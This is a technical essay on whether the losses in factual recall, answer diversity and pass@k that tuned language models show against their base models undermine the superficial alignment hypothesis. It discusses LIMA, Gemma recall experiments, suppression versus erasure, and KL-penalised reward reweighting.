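# Do Capability Losses After Post-Training Undermine the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis?

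## What the superficial alignment hypothesis says and what counts as removal

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and skill while it learns to predict text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it a style and format for its answers. A group from Meta AI and three universities proposed the hypothesis in 2023. Researchers have since found several things that assistants do worse than the raw models they were trained from, and they disagree about whether this counts against the hypothesis.

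### From base model to assistant

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example that compares Llama 3.1 405B Base with Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on it. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both models name George W. Bush. The base model then runs on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began, while Tülu 3 gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

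Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner, and the result is called a tuned model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers collect prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it learned to predict web pages.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model toward answers that score well. Training typically penalizes the language model for drifting far from a reference model, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the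 language model directly on the compared pairs.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of these methods and the one behind reasoning models. It requires tasks whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the rewarded samples more likely and the others less likely. The reward does not depend on how many ways the model has of reaching the answer.

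### The LIMA experiment

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) states the hypothesis that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

A subdistribution of formats is a portion of a base model's distribution over continuations, such as the portion that looks like complete and courteous answers from an assistant. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. These continuations come in many formats because the training text included forum threads, encyclopedia entries, exam papers and jokes.

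The LIMA paper tested the idea by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples totaling roughly 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning or preference data. Crowd workers then compared answers from the new model, also named LIMA, with those of five other assistants on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These results are dated, since they used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. People were impressed by how small the training set was. A version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples did worse than LIMA, and in a side experiment with a smaller model, up to sixteen times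 as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the grades.

This design could hardly have detected a capability loss. Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with other assistants but never with its base model, sampled one answer per prompt, and asked people which answer they preferred. A model that had lost a tenth of its rare facts, or that wrote the same story every time it was asked for one, might have scored about as well.

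### Three statements in one definition

The definition and its immediate consequence combine three statements, which are easier to follow with an example. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the minor fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The origin claim is that abilities come from pretraining. On this view, an assistant that can name the Boardwalk learned the name from a page in its pretraining text, not from fine-tuning. The selection claim is that post-training only chooses among formats the base model already has, such as whether the Boardwalk is mentioned halfway down a fan page or in a one-line reply. The third claim is a corollary that Zhou and colleagues drew themselves. If alignment is largely a matter of style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. For instance, training on a thousand answers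 about cooking and calculus should produce the one-line reply about the Boardwalk.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, divide the hypothesis in much the same way. Their version of the origin claim is stricter, because they write that the model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, while the original wording is "almost entirely". A single fact learned during fine-tuning would refute their version but not the original.

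The three statements can fail separately. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on growing sets of maths problems and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training sets grew into the thousands. This counts against the corollary, at least in mathematics. It counts against the origin claim only if the extra examples taught the models new reasoning, and the researchers allow that the models may instead have learned to apply what they already had. On the other side, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 samples was enough to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Its explanation is that the model could already reason and only had to learn to write the reasoning out.

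Developers have long used far more than a thousand examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the post-training of Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, used about 2.3 million worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the hypothesis fails as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute. Lambert may be right, but the amount of training is weak evidence about what the training does, because a developer might need two million examples to get a model to select a format reliably.

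None of the three statements is about loss. *Continually self-improving AI* concludes from the origin claim that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. This limits what post-training can add but doesn't address how much it can take away. The origin claim would remain true of a model that had forgotten the Boardwalk, because the model would still have learned about it in pretraining.

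Capability losses bear more directly on the selection claim. Favouring one format gives the others less probability, so a fact that mostly came up in those others may become rarer too. But if the Boardwalk stops coming up in any format, the hypothesis's wording does not settle whether post-training has still only chosen among formats. This is partly because, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats".

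### Counting attempts with pass@k

Much of the evidence about capability losses comes from asking a model the same question many times. The answers vary because a model normally samples each token from a probability distribution. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

For a single question the arithmetic is short. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and

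pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model names the Boardwalk in 2% of its answers. The chance of at least one success is then about 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. If post-training cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance is about 10% in a hundred attempts and 63% in a thousand. Rates this low are common in practice. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show three programming problems that their model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

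Nobody knows p in advance, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from a larger pool. They draw n answers per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random include no correct one. Substituting c/n for p in the simpler formula gives an estimate that is biased low, because (1 − p)^k is a convex curve and errors in c/n do not cancel. For example, if exactly one of 200 answers names the Boardwalk, a random 100 of them will include it half the time, so the unbiased estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.39.

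Because a benchmark score is an average over questions, one model can do better than another with a single attempt per question and worse with many. For example, an erratic model might get every question right half the time, while a steady one always gets the same 60% of questions right and never the rest. At k = 1, the steady model wins by 60% to 50%. At k = 10, the erratic model scores 99.9% and the steady one still scores 60%.

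The result also depends on how the experimenter draws the samples. Temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, and Chen and colleagues found that one model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Many experiments add top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at every step. The discarded tokens often include the right one for a rare fact, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). If a model puts 97% of its probability on wrong venues, each likelier than the Boardwalk, and 2% on the Boardwalk, then a top-p setting of 0.95 excludes the Boardwalk no matter how many samples the experimenter draws.

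### Three kinds of loss

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR models solve more problems than their starting models when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets tens or hundreds. Karouzos and colleagues measured a steep drop in the variety of answers to the same prompt, known as diversity collapse, between the Olmo 3 base model and its fully tuned assistants. The drop was larger in meaning than in wording. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested recall of rare facts by asking a base model and its tuned version for 100 areas, such as those of lakes. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples fell from 0.95 for the base model to 0.69 for the tuned version.

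That share is called the sample ceiling because no method of picking among the samples can exceed it. It is pass@k applied to recall, with a fixed k. Khalil and Mourad also gave both models the same unfinished sentence to complete. Because the prompts in this format-matched comparison are identical, the difference must come from the weights.

### Three senses of "removed"

A base model names the Boardwalk and its tuned descendant does not. At minimum, the answer has become rarer under the default prompt, which is the plain question a user would type. If the selection claim is true, we should expect some loss of this kind.

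Failure to recall a fact is also poor evidence that the fact is missing from the model. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time in at least one context close to the original source, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the name. They count it as known only if the model gets it right more than half the time on each of four test questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The frontier models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step thinking. These are tuned models, and they were not compared with their base versions, so we can't attribute the gap to post-training.

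In a stronger sense, an answer has been removed if it doesn't appear in any practical number of samples. The definition has to include a limit, such as 1,024 samples, because, as Yue and colleagues remark, even tokens drawn at random would produce the right answer given an astronomically large number of tries. Too few samples, however, can make an answer look removed when it isn't. A model that names the Boardwalk 2% of the time will still produce 128 answers without it in about one run out of thirteen.

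A fact's absence from the samples does not show that it has left the weights, either. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train already tuned models to answer factual questions, after removing any overlap between the training and test facts. The models then correctly answered, on a single try, 6–13% of the test questions whose correct answer had not appeared in 128 samples before this training. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but the researchers think that some of the facts were present and deeply suppressed. They add that their sampling measure is not meant to prove whether a fact is stored.

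In the strongest sense of removal, no small intervention restores the answer. This sense distinguishes suppression from erasure. A behaviour is suppressed if it has become rare or hard to prompt but a small intervention brings it back. It is erased if the weights no longer store it, so the model would have to learn it again.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a way to tell the two apart. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to about 96%, even when the retraining began after all the training on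 the new people. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so it cannot have taught the model those facts. For the Boardwalk, the equivalent would be to retrain the tuned model on the first gigs of other bands and then ask about Oasis.

Some recovery tests are harder to interpret than this one. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studies models deliberately made to forget something. It calls the forgetting reversible if a short retraining, on no more data than the model was made to forget, brings performance almost back to the original level. One condition retrains the model on the forgotten material itself, so the model may have relearned any fact that returns. In some models whose general performance had collapsed, prompting and worked examples didn't help, but retraining restored nearly all of it, so a test that used only prompts would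 have wrongly suggested erasure.

Suppression and erasure can happen in the same training run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then only on new people. Recall of one old set collapsed, partly returned even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly and permanently declined. They argue that learning the new facts at first pushes all the old ones in a common direction, which hides them but leaves them intact relative to one another. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. None of these three forgetting experiments reproduces how a base model is turned into an assistant. Post-training could have suppressed the Boardwalk, erased it, or done both, and a drop in pass@k would not distinguish between these cases.

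## The view that the losses contradict the hypothesis

If post-training only changes the format of a model's answers, a tuned model should do as well as its base model whenever both have to answer in the same format. Some tuned models do much worse. The argument from this observation to a contradiction has four steps:

1. Post-training only changes which of the base model's formats the tuned model uses.
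2. A prompt that puts both models into the same format should therefore draw the same content from both.
3. Under some prompts of this kind, the tuned model gives the right answer much less often than the base model.
4. So in those cases post-training changed more than the format.

Step 1 is the selection claim, read strictly. Step 2 follows from it with a little probability. A model's chance of giving answer a to prompt x is

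P(a | x) = Σ P(f | x) · P(a | f, x),

where the sum runs over formats f. The first factor is the chance that the model writes in a given format, and the second is the chance that the answer turns up in text of that format. On the strict reading, post-training changes only the first factor.

In an invented example, a base model is asked for the area of Vygozero, a lake in northern Russia. It writes like an encyclopedia half the time and like a chat partner the other half. It gets the area right in 30% of the encyclopedia texts and 5% of the chatty ones, or 17.5% overall. Post-training then raises the share of chatty answers to 90%, and the overall rate falls to 7.5%, although what the model writes within each format hasn't changed. If both models are instead given the beginning of an encyclopedia sentence to finish, both should be right 30% of the time. If the tuned model is right only 10%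 of the time, the second factor, what the model writes within a format, has changed too, and the strict selection claim is false of that model.

### Who argues this

Hardly anyone has made this argument in full, so readers have to assemble it from parts. The best-known critics of the hypothesis argue from what post-training adds. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" because of the gains they measured, including better use of new knowledge. Lambert similarly objects in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training now goes far beyond style and improves reasoning. Researchers who measure losses often just report them. Khalil and Mourad, who have the best evidence for step 3, cite the LIMA paper only once, for the view that tuning alters behaviour more than knowledge.

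Part of the case for this view comes from supporters of the hypothesis. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared answers to open-ended questions from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The base model's samples mostly contained no helpful material that the tuned model's answer left out, and with good prompts the base model could imitate the tuned one closely. Lake and colleagues counted this as further evidence for the hypothesis. If the absence of a loss supports the hypothesis, a real loss ought to count against it. But their questions concerned advice and contested topics, where one long answer can cover the content of several short ones, which doesn't help with a factual question such as the area of a lake.

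Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, comes closest to using a capability loss to draw a conclusion about the hypothesis. Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, using the same prompts for both and no chat template. The answers were scored with d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero when the answers carry no information and negative when they tend toward the wrong label. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could still tell the two kinds of text apart, so the tuned models had the information but didn't use it in their answers.

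Laubrock then combined layers from base and fine-tuned models. In Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, replacing just the first 8 layers of the base model with those from the fine-tuned version eliminated its ability to judge textbook summaries. That is hard to reconcile with a change confined to the output format, which one would expect to find in the last layers. However, the hybrid did even worse than the fine-tuned model, so combining the layers may itself have done some damage. Laubrock concludes that the hypothesis is partly supported, because it holds for how the models represent the text they are judging but not for "the model as a whole".

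I'd call this good evidence for step 4 and weak evidence of a lost ability.

 

The base models were already poor at the task. On the textbook summaries, Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after fine-tuning, and OLMo 2 was slightly below chance even before it. On a different task, judging whether a negated statement is true, fine-tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

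### Factual recall under a matched prompt

Khalil and Mourad's results show a much larger loss. They entered a contest run by AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases. The organisers banned web search and further training, so entrants had to get their facts from models as the developers had released them. They also capped the models at 32 billion parameters in total. The task covered six relations, including the area of a place, the capacity of a stadium and the city where a person died. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value.

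To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad ran a quick probe on 100 questions about areas. They worded each question in several ways, including unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is", and sampled 8 to 12 answers. They used these answers to compute the sample ceiling and the voted accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. They tested the tuned models both through the chat interface and with the completion prompts used for the base models. Four of the model families they tried had both a base and a tuned version: three from Google's Gemma series, and Mistral Nemo.

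| Pair | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Sample ceiling, base to tuned | Full-system cost of tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 to 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 to 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 to 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 to 0.87 | 0.016 |

The first three columns of figures are voted accuracies. The chat interface does not explain the Gemma 3 losses, since the tuned models do no better with the base model's kind of prompt. Under the matched prompt, Gemma 3 27B drops by 0.30 and Gemma 3 12B by 0.40. The other two pairs drop by 0.08 and 0.05, which could be noise on 100 questions.

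The last column comes from the full system that Khalil and Mourad built for the contest, which uses longer prompts. For Vygozero, the prompt contains five completed lines giving the areas of other places, such as Lake Victoria, and then a sixth line that stops just before the number. The examples run from small to large so that they don't suggest a size. The system samples 64 continuations, groups the numbers that lie within 5% of each other, and answers with the median of the largest group. For relations that can have several answers or none, it takes up to 256 samples and keeps the names that recur often enough, using thresholds fitted on the training questions. If none do, it returns an empty list. The system also prompts the model to verify the less frequent candidates for award winners, and it checks whether people are dead before prompting for where they died.

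With the base version of Gemma 3 27B, this system scored 0.684 on the official test, where 1 would mean a complete and correct answer to every question. The best chat-based system that Khalil and Mourad built with the tuned version scored 0.568, even though it had worked examples and checked each candidate answer with a yes-or-no question. The base model did better on all six relations. Its lead was 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on capacities, but only 0.012 on which countries share a border, as one would expect if tuning makes a model lose rarer facts but keep familiar ones.

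But these two systems differ in their prompts as well as their weights, so comparing them doesn't directly test step 3. To test it, Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on both models in each of the four pairs, changing only the weights. With the tuned weights, the two Gemma 3 models each scored 0.085 lower, Mistral Nemo scored 0.016 lower, and Gemma 2 27B showed no loss.

### From a lower ceiling to a forgotten fact

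Khalil and Mourad conclude from the probe that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned". Their evidence supports only the more cautious claim they make later in the paper, that the facts become "extremely rare" in its output.

The ceiling rests on very few samples. If all 100 questions were equally hard and each got ten independent samples, a success rate of 26% per sample would give a ceiling of 0.95, and a rate of 11% would give 0.69. The whole fall could therefore come from right answers becoming less than half as common, without the model losing any facts. Real questions differ in difficulty, and some answers have probably become far rarer than that, but ten samples are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero.

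Ten samples from a tuned model may also amount to fewer than ten distinct guesses. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an experiment that grouped ten answers per question by wording. The base version of Qwen3 14B produced 9.26 groups on average and the tuned version 3.58, and on more than a quarter of the questions all ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one group. A model whose samples are nearly identical has few chances to hit the right number, while a base model with more scattered guesses will sometimes land within 5% of the correct area by luck.

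The text of Khalil and Mourad's paper links the matched completion prompt to the fall from 0.95 to 0.69, but the caption of their results table describes the fall as base model against chat. If the caption is right, the ceilings do not come from a format-matched comparison.

Voted accuracy is better evidence for step 3. If post-training had only concentrated probability on the answers that were already most likely, the most frequent answer would have stayed the same, and ten samples would have revealed it more reliably. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different loss, arguing that if tuned models predicted human behaviour worse only because their outputs were more deterministic, their accuracy should have been equal or higher. In Gemma 3 27B, voted accuracy fell by 30 points, so on at least 30 of the 100 questions the right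 answer was no longer the most frequent one.

Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions that they scored, and they warn that this makes the figures a little too high. Choosing this way raises a model's score most when its results vary widely between wordings, so it could have inflated the base model's score. But the tuned model scored no higher than 0.58 with any of the completion wordings, so the gap on the base model's best wording was at least 0.30. The full-system runs, scored on separate test questions, also showed the larger losses in the two Gemma 3 pairs.

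The restriction to areas is a harder problem. A tuned model that had learned to round would lose points for answering 500 when the correct area is 536, because the error is more than 5%, yet most people would call rounding a matter of style. Voted accuracy does not separate such near misses from wild guesses. The full-system losses are averaged over all six relations, so they don't show how much of the weights-only loss falls on facts that aren't numbers.

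These points do not explain away the Gemma 3 losses. But Khalil and Mourad ran no recovery test, so the losses show only that post-training changed which answers the model favours under a fixed prompt, not that it erased the capability.

### Why some pairs lose so much more than others

Tuning lowers Gemma 3 12B's score more than Gemma 2 27B's, and a higher starting score does not explain the difference, because both base models score 0.72 on the probe. After tuning, Gemma 3 12B scores 0.32 on the completion prompt and Gemma 2 27B scores 0.64.

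Google trained the two generations differently. The *Gemma 2* (2024) report describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of a larger tuned model, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that include running code and correct answers to maths problems. Either change might be responsible for the loss. Both reports describe adding data that encourages models to hedge or refuse when they are unsure, so the presence of such data alone can't explain the difference. The models compared also differ in pretraining and size. Khalil and Mourad say that the loss depends on the tuning process and that four pairs are too few to know how widely it applies.

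A broader survey, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), also found uneven losses. It compared almost 30 combinations of model and training, and counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses because gains on other questions offset them. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many maths answers went from wrong to right. Larger models forgot less. These results can't substitute for step 3, since the base models got worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models got chat templates where available. Harmon and colleagues also caution that what they count as forgetting may be a failure to elicit information that the model still has.

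The variation between pairs weakens the argument in one way. A single counterexample would refute the claim that post-training never does more than select a format, and Gemma 3 27B is a plausible one. But Gemma 2 27B became an assistant through an ordinary commercial pipeline with no measurable loss in the full system. The loss therefore looks like a side effect of particular recipes, and the selection claim could be roughly true of some recipes and false of others. Khalil and Mourad did not test any recipe as light as LIMA's.

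### Which claim the losses count against

The losses don't count against the origin claim. Khalil and Mourad's best score came from a model with no post-training, so the facts behind it must have come from pretraining. If anything, their result supports this half of the hypothesis. The argument's first step is only about the selection claim, so the premises don't show that the whole hypothesis is false.

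On the strict reading, the selection claim fails as soon as the tuned model's answers within a fixed format differ from the base model's, whether the missing answers are suppressed or erased. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show how this can happen in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They fine-tuned three models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism, and then explicitly told them to answer from the other side. As training went on, the models increasingly picked the trained side whichever one the prompt asked for. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer belonged to the requested side. Fine-tuning on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability, which suggests it had been suppressed. Still, training changed the content of the models' answers to the same instruction.

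Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, so their results are a poor guide to how much an ordinary assistant loses. But *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a related loss in three families of ordinary tuned models. Post-training helped bring out knowledge the models already had but made them worse at using information in the prompt to override their priors.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the LIMA paper's definition concerns what alignment *teaches* a model, and nobody set out to teach Gemma 3 to get the areas of lakes wrong. On this reading, the loss is damage done in the course of the teaching, much as a student might forget some French while learning Spanish, and the definition doesn't cover it. The reply works, but the hypothesis would then describe only what post-training was intended to teach, and no capability loss, however large, could count against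 it.

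## The view that the losses are what selection produces

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that selection by itself makes some answers rarer, which is a better reply than calling the losses collateral damage. If post-training raises the share of careful, complete answers from 20% to 95%, the share of all other answers falls from 80% to 5%, and any useful answer that mostly appeared in other formats becomes rarer too. On this view, the hypothesis predicts that a model's answers will become less varied.

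Lake and colleagues write that base models give many types of response, and that fine-tuning makes some of them more likely "without changing their content". Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, suggest that tuning steers a model toward stylistic words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model already had. Both groups wanted to explain why tuned models give such uniform answers. Neither tested recall of rare facts, so using their account to explain lost facts is an extrapolation.

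### How reward training reweights answers

The mathematical core of this view comes from RLHF. Trainers usually base the penalty for drifting from the base model on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y | x) · log [P(y | x) / P_base(y | x)].

The sum runs over all answers y to the prompt x. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model concentrates on answers that the base model rarely gave. Training then maximises

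expected reward − (1/β) · KL,

so a larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers put β in front of the penalty instead, which makes their β the inverse of this one.) If the model could take on any distribution at all, the best one would be

P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

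*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so the objective's derivative with respect to an answer's probability must be the same for every answer. Setting these derivatives equal gives log P_tuned = log P_base + βr + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

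Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model can continue a user's question in three ways, and that β is 5.

| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | exp(5 × reward) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer | 0.70 | 1 | 148.4 | 103.9 | 0.971 |
| A curt answer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 3.05 | 0.028 |
| More questions | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three, which is about 107. The third continuation has become about 100 times rarer, but its probability isn't zero. The base model has about a 99% chance of producing it at least once in 100 samples, and the tuned model would need about 10,000 samples to have the same chance. A model that always gave the full answer would earn a reward of 1 instead of 0.985, but its penalty would be 0.071 instead of 0.051, so it would do worse overall.

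Even a good answer can become this rare if another answer's reward is slightly higher. The odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(β × the difference in reward), so with β at 50, a difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 1 in the table. Dierking and colleagues warn that training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference for the majority's view.

The formula also limits what reward training can do. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the base model. If the base model gives an answer no probability, the tuned model can't give it any either, which fits the claim that abilities come from pretraining.

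### From selecting formats to selecting answers

The formula covers the strict selection claim as a special case. If the reward depends only on format, exp(βr) is the same for every answer within a format, so it cancels out when we compare those answers. Post-training then changes how often the model uses each format but not the distribution of answers within it. If the reward also depends on content, that distribution changes too, although the model is still only redistributing probability among answers the base model could have written. A defender can therefore weaken the claim from selection among formats to selection among answers, and some of the cases that refute the strict version will fit the weaker one.

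The retreat is risky because the looser claim can easily become empty. For any tuned model that gives every answer some probability, however small, we can define the "reward" r of an answer as 1/β times the logarithm of its tuned probability divided by its base probability. The formula then holds exactly, even for a model trained to get every date wrong. To say anything about the world, the defender has to claim that r is roughly the reward the trainers used.

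With that restriction added, the Gemma 3 results look hard to explain. If the people or programs scoring the answers can't tell whether a figure for Vygozero's area is right, right and wrong figures earn the same reward and their relative odds shouldn't change. If they can tell, the right figure should become more likely. Either way, we wouldn't expect the right figure to stop being the model's most frequent answer, but it did on at least 30 of Khalil and Mourad's 100 questions. A reward that favoured round numbers could explain some of this, but nobody has shown that Google's did.

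The formula also applies to each training prompt separately, and unfinished sentences about lakes probably weren't among those prompts. It doesn't describe what happens on other prompts, which depends on how a change to the shared weights spreads. So although selection explains well why poorly rewarded answers become rare, it is a poor explanation of why a model starts to favour a wrong number over a right one.

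### Where the guarantee lapses

Even on the training prompts, the guarantee that no answer's probability falls to zero depends on the KL penalty, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't have. Its loss on a prompt is −log P(y*), where y* is the answer in the training set. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a good alternative or to gibberish. As Dierking and colleagues note, a model that fitted one answer per prompt perfectly would give that answer a probability of one and every other answer zero. If the training set has several answers to a prompt, a perfect fit matches their frequencies in that set, regardless of the base model's probabilities. In practice, trainers stop long before a perfect fit, so alternatives survive, but how many depends on how long and how hard they train. Later reward training doesn't necessarily restore the lost probability, because its penalty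 usually compares the model with the fine-tuned version it started from.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty has the same weakness. Korbak and colleagues show that its optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. In the example above, the probability of the full answer would rise to one, and the probabilities of the other two would fall to zero.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that under the all-or-nothing rewards of RLVR, a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that has kept every correct solution the base model could produce. A KL penalty breaks the tie. As β grows, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged. But some recent work on reasoning models omits the penalty.

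Ideal reweighting with such a reward would make correct answers more likely on every training problem, so it can't by itself explain Yue and colleagues' finding that RLVR models fall behind their base models at large k.

The last difficulty is that training doesn't reach the ideal distribution. Some developers keep the model near its starting point by stopping training early instead of using a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds for early stopping, and adds that such results are only suggestive about practice anyway. Dymetman also notes that the optimiser may not find the best available model, and that even this model may be far from the ideal distribution.

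Dymetman illustrates the second gap with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possibilities. The model picks the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't represent the ideal mix, which is the filtered base model. At β = 10, training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence, 0-0-0. It left almost none for six correct sequences that together make up about 49% of the ideal mix. A model of the same kind could have come much closer to that mix, but training on this objective didn't produce one.

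In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained models to match the base model with its incorrect answers filtered out, using objectives that penalise leaving out correct answers. On theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, their method covered more problems than any earlier method they compared it with. This makes it harder to attribute all the narrowing to selection, because if a different way of selecting correct answers loses fewer of them, some of the usual loss comes from the training method.

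### Which words tuning changes

The formula describes an ideal, so the case also needs evidence from real models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the tokens that tuning changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most likely next token. Then, for each token in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the chat model had written next.

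The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues got similar results with Vicuna, another assistant built on Llama 2, and with Mistral 7B and its tuned version. In each pair, about 5–8% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model mostly ranked the word "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length first. The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on.

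Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, consisting of a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT graded their safety. With URIAL, base Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the tuned version, and base Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67. Base Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower than its tuned version, 4.33 against 4.47.

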